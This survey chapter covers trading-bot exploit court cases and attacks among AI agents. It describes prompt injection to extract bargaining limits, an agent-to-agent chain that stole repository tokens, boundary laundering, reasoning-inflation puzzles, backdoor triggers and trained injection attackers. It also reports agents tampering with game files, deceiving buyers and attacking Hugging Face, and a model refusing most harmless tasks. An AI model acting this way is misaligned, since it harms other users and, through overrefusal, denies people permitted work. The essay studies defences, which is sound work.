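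Suppose, with invented figures, that the program raises its prices by 0.10 kroner after every purchase, regardless of size. If a trader already holds 5,000 shares, buying ten more in one order adds 500 kroner to the value of that holding at the program's buying price. A market maker that took volume into account would hardly react to ten shares, so the trick was an implementation exploit.

The two men built up a holding, pushed the price up with small purchases and sold the shares back to the program. They also did the reverse, starting with a sale. The program adjusted its prices during the return trades too, so the last shares sold back fetched less than the first, and the traders sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged one man with 42 episodes and the other with 30. Their gross profits were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,500 kroner per episode.

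The stock exchange noticed fairly quickly. Its surveillance system raised automatic alarms, and the exchange examined well over 100 cases, according to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by an official at Norway's financial regulator. On 14 March 2008, one of the shares swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it.

### Manipulation without a crime

Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two on 2 May 2012.

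The law defined manipulation to include trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure a price at an artificial level. All five judges agreed that the men's trading met both definitions. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that many speculators buy shares with no wish to own them. But unlike ordinary speculators, these two created the price swings they tried to profit from. Each artificial price was brief, but that was no defence. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that such a price need not last for any minimum time, in a case where a trader had pushed a price down for one second.

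The majority acquitted the men anyway, because Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that a statute's wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded this kind of trading as generally acceptable. The men had traded openly, given no false information and traded on too small a scale to do the wider market much harm. Timber Hill had also stopped adjusting its prices in this irrational way. In its English summary, the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) states that the men "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market".

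Webster also argued that a firm may sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect trading program and accept some losses to people who work out how it trades, because a better program could cost more than it saves. She was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to a pattern that the firm had programmed in advance. She reached her conclusion with some doubt, because the men had clearly meant to move the price and had no respectable purpose in doing so.

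Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader. A person who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop, but the program would repeat its mistake until somebody responsible for it noticed. Tønder thought the men should have told the regulator about the fault instead of using it for months. He also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered. A manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives.

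Tønder's point about learning applies to any trading program that nobody supervises closely, and an attacker has the same advantage over a frozen neural network. The point seems weaker as a reason to punish the traders, because Timber Hill chose how closely to watch its program and was in the best position to see that it was losing money. The distorted prices are a better reason, since other investors had no say in how Timber Hill ran its business.

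A month after the ruling, the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), asked in his slides, *Robotsaken*, whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other side is a robot. He did not state a general rule, stressing that courts must assess each case individually and that the majority had doubts. He also raised the possibility of making traders give up their profits without a criminal conviction.

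### Bots that relied on a relay

The New York case concerned Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Computers called validators take turns adding a new block of transactions, normally every 12 seconds. The profit available from choosing and ordering those transactions, known as maximal extractable value (MEV), can be large. For example, a bot that sees a large purchase coming can buy first, let that purchase push the price up further, and sell immediately afterwards. Traders call this a sandwich attack, and it makes the original buyer pay a higher price.

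Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble the blocks for them. A go-between called a relay keeps the contents of a block hidden until the validator has committed to it. The sandwich bots depended on this to prevent anyone from seeing and rearranging the block before it became final, because their first purchase made sense only if their sale followed in the same block.

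In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited that assumption. They ran validators and offered transactions to attract the bots. A bug in the relay let them see the bots' trades too early, and they replaced the block with one in which the bots bought but could not profitably sell. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

The bug was in the relay, and any bot that staked everything on the relay would have been at risk. By the substitution test, this was partly a fault in the environment, like the unprotected files in the chess experiments. But the size of the loss also depended on the bots' design. A bot that limited its spending on assets it might be unable to resell would have lost much less.

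### Fraud or stealing a base

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and related offences. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. It was unclear who had deceived whom, since the brothers had dealt with software and not spoken to the bots' owners. Prosecutors argued that the brothers had posed as legitimate MEV-Boost validators and then carried out a "bait and switch". The defence compared the scheme to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Unchained's *Mistrial declared after MEV brothers accused of 25 million exploit*. Baseball's rules allow a runner to dash to the next base while the other team is not paying attention.

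Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury could not agree after a highly technical three-week trial and three days of deliberation. Prosecutors quickly asked for a second trial, to begin as early as February 2026.

That trial never took place. Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She ruled that the prosecution had not shown any material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the decision of whoever receives it. The brothers had sent false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the falsified fields had no effect on what the relay did. On this reasoning, the brothers succeeded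 because of the bug, and their false data was not material, so it could not support a fraud conviction.

Clarke also rejected the claim that the brothers had implicitly promised to behave honestly. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She wrote that the scheme might have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but that this did not make it a misrepresentation. She compared it to the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets in 2022. A court overturned his fraud convictions in 2025 for similar reasons.

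Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had worried that the prosecution's theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. His concern is reasonable, because users can rarely tell from software which of its designers' expectations are binding. But it is also reasonable to worry that if only explicit falsehoods count as fraud, people who build trading systems have to anticipate every dishonest use of them, which the bots' owners had plainly failed to do.

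The ruling spares the brothers a retrial, but it is narrow. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether their conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws they had not been charged under. Other US courts do not have to follow a trial judge's opinion. Clarke also gave weight to Ethereum's not being a regulated market with rules against such conduct. If a relay operator made its users agree to terms requiring honest behaviour, prosecutors or victims might have a stronger case.

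The two acquittals rest on different grounds. The court excused the Norwegian traders even though they did what the rules of their regulated market described as manipulation. The Peraire-Bueno brothers worked in a market without such rules, and the judge found that an essential part of the alleged crime was missing.

### Flooding an exchange with orders

A trading program can also fall behind because it has too many messages to process. In "quote stuffing", a trader submits a large number of orders and cancels them almost immediately. Rival programs have to process these orders in case they matter, while the sender knows that they don't. The stalling bots in the prisoner's dilemma tournament used up their opponents' time in much the same way.

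In *Quote Stuffing*, Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016) found that over 74% of the securities listed on US exchanges had at least one short, intense spike in quoting during 2010. When quoting was intense, shares became harder to trade in large quantities, trading costs rose and prices fluctuated more over short periods.

The 74% figure includes every security that had at least one episode in about 250 trading days, so it sounds more alarming than it is. It is also hard to tell from such spikes what caused the poor trading conditions, because important company news makes traders revise their orders and prices jump even when nobody is trying to slow anyone down.

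*The Externality of High Frequency Trading* (Ye, Yao and Gai, 2012) used the Nasdaq exchange's data channels to separate the effects of congestion from those of news. Nasdaq split its stock data into six channels and assigned shares to them alphabetically by ticker symbol, so news about one company had no particular reason to affect others on its channel. Heavy message traffic in one share nevertheless slowed trading in other shares on the same channel, but not in shares on other channels. Traffic in shares on the same channel also rose and fell together to an unusual degree, as it might if someone were trying to clog the whole channel.

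Ye and colleagues also studied upgrades that took trading speeds from microseconds to nanoseconds. Cancellations per executed order rose from 26 to 32, but the extra speed had no real effect on liquidity, trading volume or how efficiently prices reflected information. This suggests that much of the extra activity did little for other investors, though it doesn't show that anyone meant to obstruct them.

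The blog post *Know Thy Model* disputes that this is evidence of quote stuffing. Its author had argued earlier that routine software bugs can produce the same seemingly malicious patterns, and recommends testing statistical models on simulated data that contains no quote stuffing. If a model detects it there anyway, its findings in real data mean little. Two programs that keep revising their orders in response to each other could also cause a burst without either owner intending one.

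The channel results are good evidence that one trader's messages can burden others, but much weaker evidence of motive. Establishing motive would require knowing who sent the orders and whether the sender profited from the delay, and the public data feeds do not identify traders.

European law relies less on motive. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation replaced the directive behind the Norwegian case. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a penalty decision by the Norwegian regulator Finanstilsynet, quotes the relevant article, which covers orders that disrupt or delay a trading system, or are likely to, and orders that overload the order book and so make genuine orders harder to identify. The orders must also send misleading signals or produce an artificial price. A program stuck in a loop might place such orders by accident. The Norwegian judges explained that the earlier rules also focused on effects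 because legislators had expected intent to be too hard to prove.

### When nobody chose the exploit

The remedies differ because the weaknesses were in different places. Timber Hill could correct its own pricing rule. The sandwich bots' owners could not repair the relay, but they could have risked less money on it. A trader caught in a flood of orders can buy faster computers, but they won't help if the exchange's own channel is congested. In that case, the exchange has to add capacity, limit the number of messages or charge for them.

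In both court cases, people had found the fault, understood it and decided to use it. Neither court had to consider a trained agent that finds a profitable pattern by itself. US prosecutors bringing a fraud case would have to prove intent, which would be difficult if the owner knew only that the agent was making money. The Norwegian definition of manipulation could cover the agent's trades regardless of intent, but a criminal court would still have to decide who, if anyone, was to blame.

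The reasons for acquitting the Norwegian traders might not protect that owner either. The majority gave weight to the fact that the two men were small traders who could do little harm, whereas an agent could repeat the same pattern in hundreds of shares at once. Tønder's advice to report the fault to the regulator also works only if somebody knows there is a fault, and an agent trained only on profit is not rewarded for recording which of its gains came from another program's mistake. Clarke's test may be easier to apply to AI agents that buy and negotiate in ordinary language, because a court can check whether their statements are true.

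## AI agents that act on messages from other AI agents

An AI agent that shops, bargains or shares work with other agents receives messages as sentences, whereas a trading program receives prices and orders as numbers. The language model inside the agent reads these messages in the same stream of text as its instructions. Developers label where each passage came from and train models to obey some sources over others, but the model still has to distinguish commands from information, and prompt injection exploits its mistakes.

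Input handling is therefore an obvious target for a rival. A seller can send the buyer's agent a message that looks like an order from the agent's own user, and the agent may carry it out. Dullien's remark that sending input is programming is almost literally true here, because the attacker can write the program in English. As with KataGo, isolation gives little protection, because an agent has to read a rival's messages to bargain with it.

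### A tournament for negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the agents differed only in their instructions, and the results can't show how different models compare. Each agent faced every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. They negotiated the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and the terms of a lease and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different points. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, the other agent's opinion of the negotiation and how many turns the negotiation took.

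Inject+Voss, the entry that claimed the most value for itself, used a prompt injection to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever that agent then made an offer less generous than the limit it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept, a technique popularised by the negotiator Chris Voss. The other agents rated Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of the field for this.

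The best entry overall told its agent to prepare thoroughly before negotiating by working through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and included safeguards to keep this preparation private. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 97th for the other side's opinion and the 93rd for value claimed. Careful preparation therefore came fairly close to injection even on value claimed, where injection did best.

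It is hard to say how much the injection itself contributed, because Inject+Voss combined it with an ordinary bargaining technique and Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a version without the injection. The overall winner bargained well and tried to keep its limits secret, so it would make a good substitution test if its safeguards worked, but they give no result for its match against Inject+Voss.

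The injection also lost partly because of the scoring, and Inject+Voss would have won if the organisers had counted only the value each agent claimed. A company that deals with the same suppliers every year has reason to care what they think of it, but a seller that meets each customer once may not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already be influencing commercial systems. That is possible, but it is very weak evidence that the person who wrote Inject+Voss worked for a company that supplies AI negotiation to large corporations.

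### A simulated market

Researchers at Microsoft compared different models in a simulated market, where some agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, let the buying agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's benefit from a purchase was

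utility = value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, the right meal at that price is worth $20 to the customer after paying. A meal from a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for is a loss of the whole price.

To test manipulation, the researchers varied a business's description of itself. Three versions used familiar sales tricks: invented awards, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. Two others contained prompt injections, one a plain command to choose that business and the other a false emergency warning against the alternatives. An honest description served as the baseline.

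These manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the emergency warning had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. The injections often led GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. Invented awards and popularity also fooled the two small models. Qwen3-14B paid manipulative businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

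These results are better evidence about the difference between weak and strong models than about current models, since the leading models of 2025 are now several generations old. The injections were also fixed text. A business that could keep adjusting its description based on a particular model's replies might have done better.

Sellers had a much simpler advantage with every model if their proposal arrived first. Buying agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Even in the test where GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, it picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Exploiting this bias passes the substitution test for an implementation exploit, because it would fail against an equally capable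 buyer that waited to compare offers. But replying quickly is also good service, and a business could profit from the bias without knowing it exists.

### A public agent with a trusted account

The agents in these two studies had roughly equal powers. In many real systems, one agent can do things that another cannot, and an attacker who can't reach the more powerful agent directly may be able to reach it through a weaker one. Lisichkin, who works for the security company Pillar, found this weakness in a public code repository where Google develops tools for building AI agents (*I'll Just Call You*, 2026).

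Anyone can propose a change to the repository. A sorting agent read each proposal, labelled it and commented on it. A separate review agent could examine code and carry out other requests, but it obeyed only comments from people the project trusted. But Google had given the sorting agent an ordinary user account with trusted collaborator status, so the review agent would obey any comment the sorting agent addressed to it.

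Lisichkin built a copy of this arrangement and put an injection in a proposed change. The sorting agent ignored his early attempts but complied once he presented the comment as a routine step in the project's procedure for handling proposals. The review agent then ran using his instructions. Because someone had left out a setting that limited its tools, it could run commands on its host computer and read the access token stored there.

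An attacker could use that token to edit other people's comments, dismiss requests for review and post approvals under the automated reviewer's name, but not to change the code. Lisichkin showed how an attacker could use these powers to make it look as though a trusted person had asked for a check of a malicious change and the change had passed.

Google fixed the problem but declined to pay a reward. Its reply pointed out that the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action to merge" the change. That is true, but the maintainer would have based that decision partly on a review history that the attacker could forge. This made the human check weaker than it looked, though a maintainer who read the code carefully might still have caught the problem.

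The project repeated the mistake over the weekend after the discovery, when it added a public agent that analysed incoming problem reports and a privileged one that wrote fixes for them. The public agent could again trigger the privileged one through the trusted account. This time the exposed credentials included a long-lived token for that account and a key to a Google cloud project. Google told Lisichkin that any code would have gone through an additional internal review before reaching its codebase. Google had removed the affected workflows by early July 2026.

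Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable agents were in production, and other people had already got the sorting agent to post text they chose, but Lisichkin demonstrated the full attack on his own copy and reports no sign that anyone carried it out on the real repository.

### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried to measure how often such attacks succeed and how much defences help. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. A coordinator handed out work to the other five, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy listed 14 ways to attack the system and wrote 50 injections for each. Injections hidden in documents and other tool outputs worked 43% of the time,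 compared with 31% for those in messages between agents, 28% for those aimed at the coordinator's handling of the work, and 19% for those typed in by a user.

The researchers then added four defences. Agents signed their messages and recorded where the contents had come from. A filter checked text entering or leaving each agent, each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication. Together these reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, and added about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

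The reduction is large, but the exact figure is doubtful. The rates Paul and Nandy list for each category with all four defences in place average about 3.2%, not 4.2%. They tested only this one system, with models from 2024, and reported the highest rate among three models for each attack. They also used a fixed set of injections and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defences might do better.

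A rate of 4.2% may also be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 4.2% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 58% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one injection will probably resist a similar one, but a seller on a busy market could easily make thousands of attempts.

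According to Paul and Nandy, signing messages cut successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but it might be less effective outside this study. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but not whether someone had deceived that agent first. In the Google repository, the comment came from the sorting agent's own account, so a valid signature would not have made it safer. The record of where the contents originated seems more useful, because it could have shown that the request came from a stranger.

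### Secure agents in an insecure system

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) follows up the idea of tracking where text comes from. It starts from CaMeL, an existing defence that splits an agent into two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the actions to take. A reading model handles web pages, emails and other untrusted text, but has no tools. A hostile email can make the reading model produce a bad summary, but it can't add an action to the plan.

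This works for a single agent but can fail when agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, researchers hid a prompt injection in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applicants' information, summarised it, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents' plans did not change, because neither planning model received the hidden text. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model then added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

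The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable if even one tool can return untrusted text. Their remedy splits each message into instructions and data. The planning model receives only the instructions, and anything that came from a tool is sent as data. The software that runs the plans blocks any message that mixes the two.

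They tested both versions on tasks in email, banking, workplace chat and travel, with 949 attempted injections for each model and set-up:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL plus separated messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

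Protecting each agent removed nearly all the successful attacks. The remaining ones, about nine out of 4,745, were all due to boundary laundering, so the main argument for separating messages is that it rules out boundary laundering by design. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a low rate of successful attacks without protection, but it also completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. The low rate is probably not a sign of good judgement, since a model that often fails to do what its user wants may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions too.

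The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the messages lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Planning without seeing the data is difficult, and stronger models are evidently better at it.

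CaMeL also fits cooperation better than competition. A buyer's planning model can write a plan in advance that accepts the cheapest offer meeting certain requirements, and leave the reading model to extract the prices. A complete plan is much harder to write for an open-ended negotiation, where each reply depends on the last one. Even with a perfect plan, a seller can mislead the buyer by lying about price or quality, because the reading model takes that information from the seller's messages.

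### Making a model think for longer

An injection can also waste an agent's time and its developer's money without changing the agent's answer. Developers usually pay for a reasoning model's intermediate text by the token, which is roughly a short word. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid laborious puzzles in the material a model consulted to answer a question. The model worked on the puzzles, then gave the user a correct answer that did not mention them.

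On three sets of questions, this multiplied the amount of reasoning by 13, 46 and 12. Puzzles hidden in images multiplied it by at most 2.7. With coding agents, the largest increase was 17 times according to the paper's abstract and 12.7 times according to its main text. The puzzles that increased reasoning the most were not the ones that people find hardest. On average, three models used about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku and about 9,000 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

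The cost depends on the model. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 20,000 extra tokens would cost $5.40. People on a flat subscription would not notice the cost, because the company that runs the service pays it, but they might notice the delay.

As in the tic-tac-toe crashes, the victim uses up its own resources. A limit on reasoning prevents a huge bill, but a model that reaches the limit may return an incomplete or empty answer. Kumar and colleagues tested several defences and found that most either didn't work well or made the model worse at its task. They also found that newer models could use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, which makes the attack more expensive for the victim.

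Reasoning models waste computation even when nobody is attacking them. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may produce long, repetitive reasoning about a sum as simple as 2 + 3. In *BadThink* (2025), a hidden trigger lengthened a response from about 300 tokens to about 10,000, and the time to generate it from 5 or 10 seconds to several minutes. But that attack requires someone to tamper with the model before its owner starts using it, which a rival in a negotiation can't normally do.

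Kumar and colleagues measured reasoning, not lost games or sales. The damage to a competing agent would depend on how much speed matters. In the Magentic market, where buyers nearly always took the first proposal, a seller that took several minutes to answer would have lost most of its customers.

### Attacks that training discovers

People wrote all the attacks described so far in this section, so the attacks are strong evidence that agents are vulnerable but provide little evidence about whether an agent would find them without help. *Learning to Inject* (2026) treats the search for an injection as a reinforcement learning problem, much as Gleave and colleagues did with their robots. The attacker adds one token at a time to a piece of text, the victim reads the text, and the attacker earns a reward if the injection works.

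The difficulty is that good models resist almost every early attempt. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains why this stops training. The attacker writes K injections for the same task and learns from the difference between those that work and those that fail, so it learns nothing if they all have the same result. If each works with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

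1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

With groups of eight, 94% of groups are useful when the success rate is 30%, but fewer than 1% are when it is one in a thousand. The Go attackers had the same problem and solved it by practising on early, weak versions of KataGo, and *Climbing the Hill* also trains its attacker on a curriculum. A weaker method can fail altogether, as in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), where an attacker that searched through strings of random tokens never broke the leading browser agents within its budget. The paper warns that this result does not rule out success by stronger attackers.

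OpenAI has trained a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a method close to league training, in which an attacker and a varied population of defenders learn at the same time. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and control over one tool response or a few unimportant files. It can test draft injections on the defender before submitting a final one. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. Training used computing power on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

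The attacker could sometimes cheat by changing parts of the defender's situation that no real attacker would control, so the researchers checked every attack and gave invalid ones no reward. Without those checks, the attacker might have learned to exploit the training environment instead of other models.

GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest than human experts had, and it found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also used prompt injection on an AI that ran a real vending machine. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls its most robust model so far, but it says robustness "remains far from solved".

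GPT-Red reliably breaks GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 had a perfect score in the CaMeL experiments. Peters-Gill and colleagues had warned that the score might reflect the particular attacks in their benchmark. The retrained KataGo likewise withstood known attacks but lost to new ones. GPT-5.6's results call for the same caution until someone outside OpenAI trains a strong attacker against the finished model.

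GPT-Red is good evidence that training can discover injections that people have missed. But OpenAI told the attacker to find injections and gave it a place to put them, while the tic-tac-toe player had no such guidance. GPT-Red is therefore not evidence that an agent rewarded only for winning would start using injections.

### Attacks that agents choose for themselves

There is far less evidence of agents deciding by themselves to attack another agent's input. The clearest case in the published research is still Gemini 3.1 Pro's plan to plant a false system message during a bargaining game. In other similar cases, the agents did not attack a competitor's input. The losing models in Palisade's chess study tampered with the game's files. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which was not competing with them. Hugging Face described their campaign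 as thousands of individual actions, according to Scientific American.

Competition seems to encourage ordinary deception. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. These lies are not implementation exploits, because they could also fool a careful human buyer.

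Injections can also arise or spread without an attacker choosing each step, and an agent that passes one on is acting more like the carrier of an infection than a player trying to win. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites two reports that OpenAI published in September 2026, one on self-replicating injections and one on injections that models generate in summaries of their own earlier work. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) cites earlier studies in which one compromised agent spread harmful behaviour through a network.

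### Training models to resist

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They also note that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerabilities rather than their goals. Most of the cases here are of that kind. One response is to make the models themselves harder to fool.

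Making the model itself better at resisting manipulation helps everywhere, including where restricting its tools can't. A negotiating agent needs to know its own price limit, so no restriction on its tools will stop it from revealing that limit, but a better model might keep it secret. Models have become much more resistant since 2024, but trained attackers have still succeeded against them, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Models can also be too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the CaMeL experiments, perhaps because it recognised a benchmark about injections.

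### Separate identities and narrow permissions

Limiting what an agent can do helps even when its model follows malicious instructions. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with very few powers, instead of a trusted person's account, and preventing any agent from triggering a more powerful one without a check that an injection can't forge. Either measure would have stopped the attack on Google's repository. In Paul and Nandy's tests, limiting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt to gain extra powers. These are the best precautions to take first because they take little effort and don't depend on predicting what an attacker will write.

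These protections help much less when the harmful action is one the agent is supposed to take. A shopping agent must be able to pay, and a payment to the wrong restaurant looks the same as a payment to the right one. A spending limit or a request for the customer's approval would reduce the damage, but approving every order may take the customer as much effort as placing it.

### Shared rules and liability

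Hammond and colleagues also propose secure protocols for interaction, monitoring, and adversarial testing of whole groups of agents. Some protocols already exist, including one for payments that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses signed "mandates" to record what an agent may buy. These records could help settle who authorised a disputed payment, but they don't show whether the agent chose the seller for a good reason.

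The organiser of a market could hold back all proposals until a deadline, which would remove the reward for answering first without changing any model. It could also expel sellers whose descriptions contain commands to other people's agents, but it would have to detect the commands and stop expelled sellers from returning under other names. Strict filtering would also sometimes penalise honest businesses.

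Liability could discourage attackers that a market can't catch in advance. The acquittals over trading bots suggest that courts may hesitate to punish people for outwitting a badly designed program. An injection that poses as a message from the buyer's own system is easier to call fraud, because it misrepresents who sent it. A company whose bill was inflated by a puzzle hidden in a web page might need a different law, or a contract that forbids such tricks, because the puzzle contains no false claim. If an agent devised the injection by itself, courts wouldn't have to decide what its operator intended if a rule held the operator responsible for the damage. Such a rule would also give operators a reason to read their agents' messages, though this becomes expensive when there are 120,000 negotiations to check.
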